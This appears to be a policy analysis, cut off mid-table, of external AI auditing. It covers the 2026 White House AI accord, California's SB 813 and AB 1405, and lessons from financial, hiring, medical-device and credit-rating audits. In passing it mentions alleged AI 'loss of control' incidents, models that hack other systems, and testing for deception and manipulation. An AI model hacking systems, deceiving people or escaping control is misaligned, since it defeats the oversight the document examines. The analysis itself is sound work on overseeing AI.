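Investors have reason to worry about lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state attorney general alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Shareholders would bear much of the cost if the state won, but they would also bear much of the cost of a delayed product, so they may prefer a quick, reassuring audit.

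### The White House accord

The most visible demand for evaluators comes from a public promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary, though the text adds that it may make sense to turn them into law later.

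The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders asks each company to set up internal controls against dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems. An internal team checks the controls, and the company also works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether they are "operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A board committee receives the reports.

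Assessing whether controls operate as intended is close to a compliance audit. If a company intends its filter to block only the most obvious requests for help with a weapon, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter works. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also names no auditors, testing standards, penalties or supervising agency.

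On 3 December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The board committees will also aim to meet by the later date. The audits have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and wait years for a report.

Anthropic had already announced its arrangement with Accenture when it signed the accord. In October it gave six METR employees much wider access than the accord requires. The accord therefore wasn't the reason Anthropic brought in evaluators, although it may make that decision harder to reverse.

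OpenAI linked its November agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to the accord. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which sounds more like technical help than an audit. ITPro describes the four projects as concentrating on alignment and monitoring, while the accord also covers biological and chemical threats.

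In mid-September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside evaluators would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the company's pilot much more restrictive. In thezvi's view, the pilot plausibly satisfies the six-company accord but clearly falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the pilot, and thezvi notes that it did not mention the pledge. Because the accord is loose, it may have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet than Altman's pledge.

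Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceX will be a better test of whether the accord creates new demand. Google and Meta let METR test internal models earlier in 2026, but a standing relationship with an outside auditor would be a bigger commitment. All four now have the same 31 December deadline as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Political support for the promise may not last. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the administration had distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, and that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The accord followed a series of alarming incidents and came shortly before the November elections. If public concern fades, a company could quietly end its auditor's contract without breaking any law.

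### Who volunteers

Voluntary audits can also give a misleading picture of the industry. Suppose ten companies train powerful models. Seven have good safeguards and hire auditors because they expect to pass. Three know their safeguards are poor, so they decline. The auditors truthfully report that every company they examined passed. A legislator might conclude that the industry is safe, even though three of the ten companies are dangerous and no outsider has examined them.

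Supporters of voluntary credentials reply that customers can learn from a company's refusal to be audited. Once the seven careful companies can show that they passed, customers will suspect the other three. The best of those three will then want an audit to distinguish itself from the other two, and the next best will follow for the same reason, until only the worst company is left unaudited and customers can tell which one it is. The Alliance for Secure AI made a simpler version of this argument for SB 813 in the summer of 2026, when it told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that an advanced safety tier would give developers who exceeded the minimum "a credible way to show it".

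This can work, but only if people can see who refused, trust the audits and treat the holdouts differently. The White House accord shows how hard it is to interpret a refusal. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. AMD is not known for training frontier models, so its missing signature means little. Microsoft does train models, but it might not have signed because it disliked the terms or because nobody asked it to.

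California's enacted laws make a developer's refusal even harder to notice. Legislators dropped the advanced safety tier, so SB 813 gives a credential to the evaluator but nothing to the developer that hires one. Under AB 1405, only the audited company receives the audit report. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell a developer that was never audited from one that failed an audit and didn't disclose it. SB 53 helps somewhat by requiring large frontier developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in their safety work, but the developers write those disclosures themselves.

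California could make it easier to see which developers refuse to hire an evaluator, without requiring them to hire one. The agency could require independent verification organizations (IVOs) to publish which developers they assess, and the dates and scope of each assessment, as a condition of designation. There are so few frontier developers that readers would soon notice which names were missing.

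## What happened when other fields regulated their auditors

California has not yet opened its register of AI auditors, and Illinois's first audits of frontier developers are more than a year away, so nobody can yet measure either law's effects. Company accounts, hiring software, medical devices and credit ratings have longer regulatory records. None closely resembles frontier AI, but governments regulated each differently, so comparing them gives some idea of which rules matter.

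| Field | Must companies undergo a check? | Who may do the checking? | Does anyone re-check the work? | Who pays for a bad check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company accounts since 2002 | Yes, and they already had to | Registered audit firms | Yes, through regular inspections | The audit firm, through official sanctions |
| New York City hiring software since 2023 | Yes, every year | Anyone independent | Rarely | The employer, through fines |
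| EU medical devices before 2017 | Yes, for riskier devices | Bodies that a government approved | Left to each member state | Depended on national law |
| US credit ratings since 2010 | No, though many financial rules relied on ratings | Registered agencies, for official purposes | Yes, through yearly reviews | The agency, through lawsuits and sanctions |

### Inspecting the auditors of listed companies

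American listed companies have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. Their record can therefore show what happens when a government starts supervising auditors that companies already have to hire, but not what a new audit requirement achieves.

For nearly 25 years before 2002, audit firms supervised one another through peer review. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors review a sample of each firm's audits to check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

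Some foreign governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even auditors of companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also manipulated their reported profits less. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began.

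Auditors in both groups had to register, and all their clients had to be audited, so the difference is good evidence that inspection achieves something registration doesn't. This counts against California's AB 1405, which registers auditors but provides for no routine inspections. The comparison is imperfect because governments that keep American inspectors out may differ in other ways that affect auditors. But the effect appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one, so the presence of a local audit regulator is less likely to explain it.

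Inspections also seem to improve work that the inspectors never look at. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. The PCAOB's inspections did not cover these companies' audits, but the audits still improved after it first inspected the auditor, and by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. An AI regulator that re-checked a few of an evaluator's assessments might also improve the rest.

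Investors reacted more strongly to unexpected profit figures after the PCAOB began inspecting companies' auditors. When a company reports surprisingly high profits, its share price should rise more if investors believe the figures. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) compared these reactions before and after the PCAOB's first inspections. For clients of the large American firms, the reaction to a given surprise grew by almost 20% relative to companies whose foreign auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. Clients of small firms also showed a significant increase. The PCAOB spread its first inspections of small firms over three years, so the researchers could compare inspected firms with those still awaiting inspection.

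Sarbanes-Oxley also introduced stricter rules on companies' internal controls, which might have reassured investors on their own. But the effect was even stronger among companies exempt from the most demanding of those rules. A bigger weakness is that the study measures investors' beliefs, which could have been wrong. Gipper and Leuz had also held research and advisory posts at the PCAOB, though the PCAOB did not fund the study.

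The closest financial equivalent to California's covered AI audits is the audit of a company's internal controls. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found signs that inspections prompted auditors to fix weaknesses in this work, even though doing so risked losing clients. The article explains that better work tends to raise the auditor's fee and produce more adverse opinions, and both make the client more likely to dismiss the auditor.

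The duty to undergo an audit did not change, so the improvement must have come from the supervision of auditors, and inspections seem to account for most of it. The studies can't fully separate the effect of inspections from the effect of the penalties behind them, and inspectors with no power to punish might have had much less effect.

The PCAOB's inspectors have a big advantage over anyone who might inspect AI evaluators, because accountants have detailed standards for how much evidence an auditor needs. An inspector could apply similar standards to an AI compliance audit, for example by checking whether the auditor saw records of the tests a developer had promised to run. Adequacy assessments have no comparable standards yet.

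But AI audits would be easier to inspect because there are few frontier developers. The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in 2025. Illinois may receive fewer than ten AI audits a year, so a second team could re-check every one if the state had the right to see the unredacted reports.

### The small auditors that left

Supervision can also work by driving bad auditors out. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley. On average, those that left had worse peer reviews and inspection reports than those that stayed, and were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken the PCAOB's rules. Their former clients moved to auditors that were more willing to warn that a client might fail.

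Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, tested the same claim and did not find that the auditors who left were worse than the small firms that replaced them. They judged auditors by how often client companies later had to correct their figures and how far those companies' profits depended on managers' discretionary accounting choices.

These measures reflect audit quality more directly than whether a firm followed the PCAOB's rules. A small firm that had already decided to leave had little reason to comply with new rules, and one that struggled with the paperwork might still have been good at auditing. But corrections to accounts are fairly rare and have many causes, so they might not reveal a real difference between auditors. It is therefore unclear whether the departures themselves improved audits.

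The market for company audits could lose 600 small firms and keep working, but AI evaluation has only a handful of established groups. If a demanding regime led two of them to leave, developers might struggle to find a specialist in biological weapons or loss of control. Small non-profits with excellent researchers but nobody to handle compliance could be the first to leave, while large accounting firms would have the staff to stay. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring little paperwork and focusing on whether the technical work was sound.

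### When the inspector weakens

More than 20 years of inspections have not made auditors reliable. The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts themselves may still have been correct. In March 2025 the PCAOB put the rate across all the firms it inspects at 46% for 2023 and 39% for 2024. Among the small firms it inspects every three years that are outside the big international networks, the rate was 67% in 2023 and 61% in 2024.

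Those numbers exaggerate the problem, because the PCAOB selects most audits for inspection based on risk (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). But even the largest firms had poor results. The rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

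George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that audits improved that fast. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. Between the two sets of inspection reports, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce staff. The PCAOB published a study explaining the 2024 improvement but nothing similar about the much larger one in 2025.

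Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings that inspectors had proposed. He has no direct evidence and admits he is speculating. He relies partly on the dates of the four reports, which were spread over nine weeks in 2026 but were all the same the year before. The spread would make sense if some firms had challenged their drafts.

Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Inspectors were still finding problems at the two largest firms outside the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton, which had rates of 34% and 33%. This pattern is consistent with a real improvement at the Big Four, but also with Kramer's suspicion that the most influential firms got special treatment. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the law keeps the draft reports confidential.

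An AI regulator would face the same doubts if its inspection results suddenly improved. Congress could ease those doubts by requiring the regulator to publish how many draft findings it dropped or softened, and why. A fixed minimum number of re-checks would also help, because a new administration could not quietly stop doing them. The system would still be vulnerable to politics. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, which survived only because the Senate removed that provision.

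### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires audits but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does very little to control the auditors. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check each tool for racial and gender bias every year and post a summary of the results online. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the outcome but needs no licence, accreditation or registration.

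The audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, its impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio, but not to reach 0.8 or to stop using a biased tool.

A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits for the paper *Null Compliance* (2024). The students searched as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. With some later help from the employers, the researchers found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 had published both.

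The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer largely decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or has a dominant influence on the decision. So if two companies use the same software, one can skip the audit by saying its recruiters give more weight to interviews. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

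The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors had said in interviews that many tools, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer could reasonably conclude that a fine of up to $1,500 a day was less risky than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit.

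The auditors themselves had problems that a licensing system might have reduced. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or knew the field well. Some employers conducted early audits in-house, arguing that another of their own departments was independent. Auditors disagreed about whether they could advise a client and then audit it. One described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split between men and women. Another said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a bad-faith auditor could easily select records that made a tool look excellent.

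Even a good auditor could struggle to get the necessary data. The law applies to employers, but most of them rent their tools from software companies, which often hold the data and have no duty to provide it. Auditors sometimes had to press these vendors hard, and confidentiality agreements hindered them. A frontier AI law avoids this problem if it places the duty on the company that trains the model.

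The city barely re-checked any of this work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review of the city's enforcement that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. The officials had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped.

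The city relied on complaints to find violations, and that worked no better. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The city has since agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

A better hotline would have a limited effect, because job applicants rarely know that an algorithm rejected them or that the algorithm should have been audited. AB 1405 also depends on complaints. An auditor's employees would know far more than a job applicant, but there will be few of them and they may fear for their careers. California's agency should therefore read a sample of audit reports without waiting for someone to complain.

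Illinois's frontier AI law, like New York City's hiring law, requires an audit without licensing the auditor. The Illinois law should be harder to evade, because a developer with revenue of $600 million can't easily claim to be below a $500 million threshold, whereas an employer can redescribe how its recruiters use a score. Outsiders can also name most of the companies that Illinois covers, so they would notice a missing audit.

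New York's experience gives no reason to expect the audits themselves to be good. Licensing would have excluded the in-house auditors, but it would not have made employers admit that the law applied to them or publish bad results. The city needed a clearer definition of when the law applied, and officials who checked compliance, to make employers do that.

### Certified breast implants

Government approval of auditors can fail too. In 2010 the French authorities found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had made breast implants from industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. The German company TÜV Rheinland had audited PIP's quality system as a government-approved notified body. PIP itself had chosen TÜV Rheinland, as the rules allowed.

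Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone.

The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body had to do. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations, including deciding whether the certificate could stand.

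This is a reasonable reading of the directive then in force, but it discourages certifiers from looking closely. A certifier that never opens the invoices is less likely to find evidence that would oblige it to act.

PIP had to use a certifier with official status, but this did not protect patients because nobody had to compare the paperwork with the product. An AI audit could fail in the same way if a developer showed its auditor a well-run testing programme for one version of a model and sold a version with weaker safeguards. An auditor that examined only the programme would pass the developer. To catch the switch, the auditor would have to test the model that customers use, preferably without warning.

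Business records could help AI auditors too. Large training runs use a lot of computing power, so an auditor who compares electricity or cloud bills with the developer's list of models might discover a model the developer left out. A law could give auditors the right to see those records and require them to check, even when they suspect nothing.

In 2017, the EU adopted a regulation that required notified bodies to reapply for approval under stricter criteria and to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers. Fewer bodies initially won approval than had worked under the old directive, and manufacturers waited a long time for certificates. The EU later postponed its deadlines, partly to keep existing devices on the market.

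Stricter approval contributed to the delays, as did the regulation's demand for more evidence from manufacturers. The EU had raised its standards for certifiers while increasing the work it needed from them. An American AI law that set strict standards for IVOs and a fixed deadline for hiring one could easily repeat this mistake, and legislators would then face pressure to postpone the deadline, as the EU did.

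### Credit ratings and the fear of lawsuits

The United States tried to improve credit ratings by making it easier to punish the agencies that issue them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, it had relied mostly on official recognition. Federal and state rules gave special weight to ratings from agencies the SEC recognised. SEC staff based recognition mainly on whether investors already considered an agency's ratings credible, which favoured well-known agencies and did little to test whether their ratings were accurate.

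A 2006 law created a registration system for credit rating agencies and let the SEC remove any that lacked adequate resources. Agencies had already given high ratings to many of the mortgage securities that defaulted in 2007 and 2008, so registration had little chance to prevent the crisis. The older system of recognition deserves more of the blame, because under it many investors needed a rating from a recognised agency whether or not they found it informative.

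California would run a similar risk if it bought AI only from developers that a designated IVO had assessed, because some developers would pay for the credential and care little about the assessment. The state would need to check the IVOs' work before relying on them.

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Rating agencies had usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that their ratings were opinions, which the First Amendment protects. Plaintiffs had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under Dodd-Frank, they only had to show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The SEC also gained the power to suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings proved inaccurate.

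Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the Act, using data from 2006 to 2012. They found that the agencies had become more pessimistic but no more accurate:

| Measure | Change after Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|
| Odds that a bond got a "speculative" (risky) rating | 1.19 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high |
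| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | 0.65%, down from 1.02% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | 1.25%, down from 2.46% |

The smaller price falls suggest that investors had begun to give less weight to the agencies' warnings. The bond market's reaction to upgrades did not change. Dimitrov and colleagues explain this by the one-sided penalties, since an agency could expect a lawsuit for giving a good rating to a company that then collapsed but was unlikely to be sued for giving a poor rating to a company that survived.

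The measure of false warnings is crude because it counts every bond with a speculative rating that did not default within a year, although such a rating means only that default is more likely than usual. The economy was also recovering from a severe recession, which could have helped more risky companies survive. The researchers allowed for economic conditions and found no similar pattern around the 2001 recession, so the recovery probably doesn't explain the whole result.

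By contrast, *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, by Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, found that ratings became more informative after Dodd-Frank, except for highly complex assets. The two studies disagree about ordinary bonds, so we can't conclude that liability always makes evaluators worse. But neither is very encouraging for AI, because the systems being evaluated are extremely complex.

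Excessive caution also harms the companies under review. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the Act than similar companies without ratings. An AI evaluator that exaggerated risks could similarly delay a useful model. Some bias towards caution is easier to defend when the possible harm is a catastrophe, but it still makes warnings less informative. If two of 20 models are dangerous, an evaluator that warns about all 20 will catch both, but the government will learn almost nothing about which two they are. It would learn much more from warnings about only three models that included those two.

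Dimitrov and colleagues found the strongest effects in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced little competition from Fitch, a third agency, and so had more future business to lose. In those industries, the odds of a false warning were about eight times as high as before. AI evaluators also have few competitors, so the leading ones might react just as strongly to one-sided penalties.

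### Lawsuits against AI evaluators

People harmed by an AI model might want to sue the evaluator that approved it, especially if the developer could not pay. Courts have disagreed about whether certifiers are liable to people harmed by products they certified. In 2013 a French commercial court held the certifier TÜV Rheinland liable to women with PIP breast implants, while the German courts that had considered similar claims by then had rejected them, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. In the Schmitt case, the EU Court of Justice said that notified bodies, which certify medical devices, exist to protect patients, but it left the conditions for liability to national law.

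The federal FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed IVOs would settle most of this in the evaluators' favour. Dodd-Frank provides an argument for some protection. When one of its provisions made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings in the official documents for new securities, the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC had to suspend the provision for those products.

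AI evaluators could also withdraw. A non-profit with a few dozen employees can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and its insurer may be unwilling to cover it. If evaluators withdrew, a developer legally required to hire one might be unable to comply.

The FRONTIER Act's immunity goes too far because it would protect a reckless IVO. An IVO could skip half of its planned tests, sign the report anyway and face no lawsuit from the victims. Congress could instead protect evaluators that investigated properly but reached the wrong conclusion, while letting people sue those that recklessly failed to do the work. Schmitt made this kind of complaint about TÜV Rheinland, which she said had failed to look at records that would have revealed the fraud. A cap on damages would keep the risk insurable.

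Dodd-Frank's standard for lawsuits also concerned failure to investigate, yet it may have made ratings too pessimistic. Regulators could counter this by penalising false alarms as well as missed dangers. Under the accuracy pay in the Gujarat experiment, errors in either direction cost auditors money. For AI, a regulator that tests evaluators on models with hidden flaws could include some models without any, so that an evaluator would fail the test if it condemned every model or approved them all.

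## How company support and opposition shaped the bills

California's auditor laws leave out most of the rules, such as routine inspections by officials, that improved audits in other fields. Developers and trade groups took public positions on both laws, so they may be partly responsible for the omissions. Comparing the dates of their statements with the text of the bills at the time narrows down what each could have influenced.

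### SB 813 from January to September 2026

The 5 January 2026 version of SB 813 no longer protected certified developers in court, but it would give a state commission the new role of designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). These would certify AI models and decertify any that fell short.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) listed only SB 813's sponsor, Fathom, and 21 individuals in support. The opponents included business groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, but also the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Consumer Attorneys of California and the Children's Advocacy Institute. Some opponents may have been objecting to the 2025 version, since the analysis also repeats cost estimates for provisions no longer in the bill. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

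In June, Senator McNerney and Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan agreed to make SB 813 and AB 1405 work together. In their announcement, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* (EIN Presswire), McNerney stressed that the commission's standards would be voluntary. The new text, dated 16 June, added the commission's two tiers of safety standards.

This version had different supporters. For its hearing on 1 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) listed child safety, privacy and AI safety groups among the supporters, while all the remaining opponents were business groups. It listed neither Anthropic nor OpenAI on either side.

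Open lobbying influenced the committee's amendments but did not change the basic plan. Encode, an AI safety group, worried that the governor would appoint most of the commission, so McNerney gave one appointment each to the Assembly Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee. The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not know enough to set standards for every industry that uses AI. Other amendments directed the commission to consult outside groups and to follow existing standards where practicable.

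The same amendments also favoured accountants. They gave a practising accountant a seat on the commission and added a reference to "internal controls", a term from financial auditing, to the minimum standards. The commission was later dropped, but internal controls became central to the enacted definition of a covered AI audit. The analysis attributes these changes only to "stakeholder feedback", so it is unclear who asked for them.

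The largest change came in August:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August | The Assembly Appropriations Committee passes SB 813 by 11 votes to 3, with the commission still in it |
| August, exact day unclear | Politico reports that Anthropic supports SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 24 August | McNerney removes the commission and both tiers of standards |
| 25 August | The Business Software Alliance (BSA) welcomes the removals but still opposes the bill |
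| 26 August | Legislators amend the text for the last time |
| 30 August | The Assembly passes it by 67 votes to 6, and no senator votes against the final version |
| 9 September | OpenAI endorses both bills, and Governor Newsom signs them |

Business groups had attacked both the commission and the standards, so the removals gave them much of what they wanted. The Business Software Alliance wrote that the removals were appropriate. But cost is another plausible reason for the change, since a new commission needs funding and SB 813 had just been through the committee that screens bills for cost. McNerney may also have worried about a veto, because Newsom had rejected a much broader AI safety bill in 2024.

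Legislators amended the text the day after BSA's letter but did not meet all its requests, leaving out the protection it wanted for companies that skip audits. BSA also argued that companies should manage risks through their own impact assessments and risk management programmes, which it said would avoid the problems of third-party audits. Self-assessment does avoid those problems, but it does not provide an independent opinion.

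OpenAI endorsed SB 813 15 days after BSA, a trade group it belongs to, opposed the bill. Most of BSA's more than 40 members sell business software and do not train frontier models. They might worry that customers will start to expect audits of ordinary products, while OpenAI has more reason to care about how the state treats catastrophic risk. A trade group's letter is therefore weak evidence of what any one member wants.

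OpenAI endorsed four California bills after they had passed the Legislature, too late to affect the text or the votes. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), announced the support in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The endorsement could have reassured Newsom, but SB 813 reached him at 4 p.m. on 8 September and he signed it the next day, so he had probably already made up his mind.

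Anthropic's influence is harder to judge. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* says that Politico had noted the company's endorsement the previous month, but the endorsement could have come before or after the removals on 24 August. If Anthropic endorsed the bill before the removals, it was willing to accept a state body that wrote safety standards; otherwise, it supported a much thinner bill. Both versions were voluntary and would not have required Anthropic to hire an evaluator.

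### AB 1405 and the missing profession

AB 1405 became broader as it moved through the Legislature, but it will also start later. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in July 2025 would have required auditors to enrol from 2027, but only if they performed audits that a state statute required an independent auditor to carry out. California had no such requirement for AI, so hardly anyone would have had to enrol. The enacted law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, even if the company commissioned the audit voluntarily, but auditors don't have to register until 2029.

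BSA opposed both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Four other trade groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had sent a letter opposing AB 1405. They called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits.

The Assembly committee's staff used this letter to argue for regulating auditors. They said the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who could conduct them, which the two bills would help build. TechNet nevertheless opposed SB 813 because it did not want California to write its own standards while other states and national bodies were writing theirs. BSA thought the state should decide which uses of AI need an audit before regulating auditors.

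Each objection is reasonable by itself, but together they would prevent legislators from ever starting, because they could not require audits until a profession existed and could not regulate the profession until audits were under way. The trade groups propose letting international standards bodies build the profession first. That could work for ordinary business software, but those bodies often take years to agree on a standard, and frontier models change every few months.

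Opponents of audit duties have been very successful in California. The committee's analysis names four bills from 2025 that dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits. One covered frontier models, one covered health care and two covered companion chatbots. By July 2026 the state had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The most important of those four bills was SB 53, California's frontier safety law. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a requirement that large developers undergo annual compliance audits. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

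Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* reports that legislators removed the audit section in early September 2025 and that technology companies had fought similar audits before. If the companies' main objection was a shortage of auditors, a wait of more than four years should have largely met it. The removal suggests that some opponents disliked the audits themselves, though it does not show which companies asked for it.

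Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, within days of the removal. In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI had asked California to let developers satisfy state rules by following federal or international ones (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

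A year later, Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". That may be true of the company's position since the bill became law, but his post gives no indication that OpenAI had fought it.

New York's RAISE Act also lost an audit requirement during negotiations, and Lehane lists it as another law that OpenAI has supported. The removal is further evidence that audit requirements were hard to pass in 2025, but it does not alone show whether a developer, a trade group or the governor's office wanted the requirement gone.

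### Illinois, Massachusetts and Congress

Illinois was an exception. SB 315 kept its yearly compliance audit, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported the bill. OpenAI also had a wider purpose. With Congress deadlocked, it wanted to persuade several large states to pass similar laws that Congress could later copy, a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism". *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) describes the aim as safety laws "that the industry can live with".

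Illinois went further than California or New York. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois approach. He had criticized the company's political strategy, so his reaction is better evidence of the law's strength than an ally's praise would be.

A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over it. Yet Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI accepts a duty to undergo audits but wants a lighter one than the proposal would impose, or if it changed its mind. A company's general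 statement of support for audits doesn't specify which requirements it would accept.

OpenAI is similarly vague about federal legislation. Lehane called for mandatory national rules, including requirements for independent assessment, and said OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". He endorsed four California bills by name but not the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors had introduced seven weeks earlier. The specific endorsements deserve more weight because a company can back a general principle and still oppose every bill that would put it into practice.

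### Four explanations

Developers' support for these bills has at least four possible explanations, each leading to different predictions about when developers would support a bill and what would happen to its text.

| Explanation | When a company should endorse | What should happen to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies endorse what costs them little | After legislators remove the expensive parts | It gets weaker before the endorsement |
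| Company support wins votes for real duties | Before the deciding votes | The duty survives |
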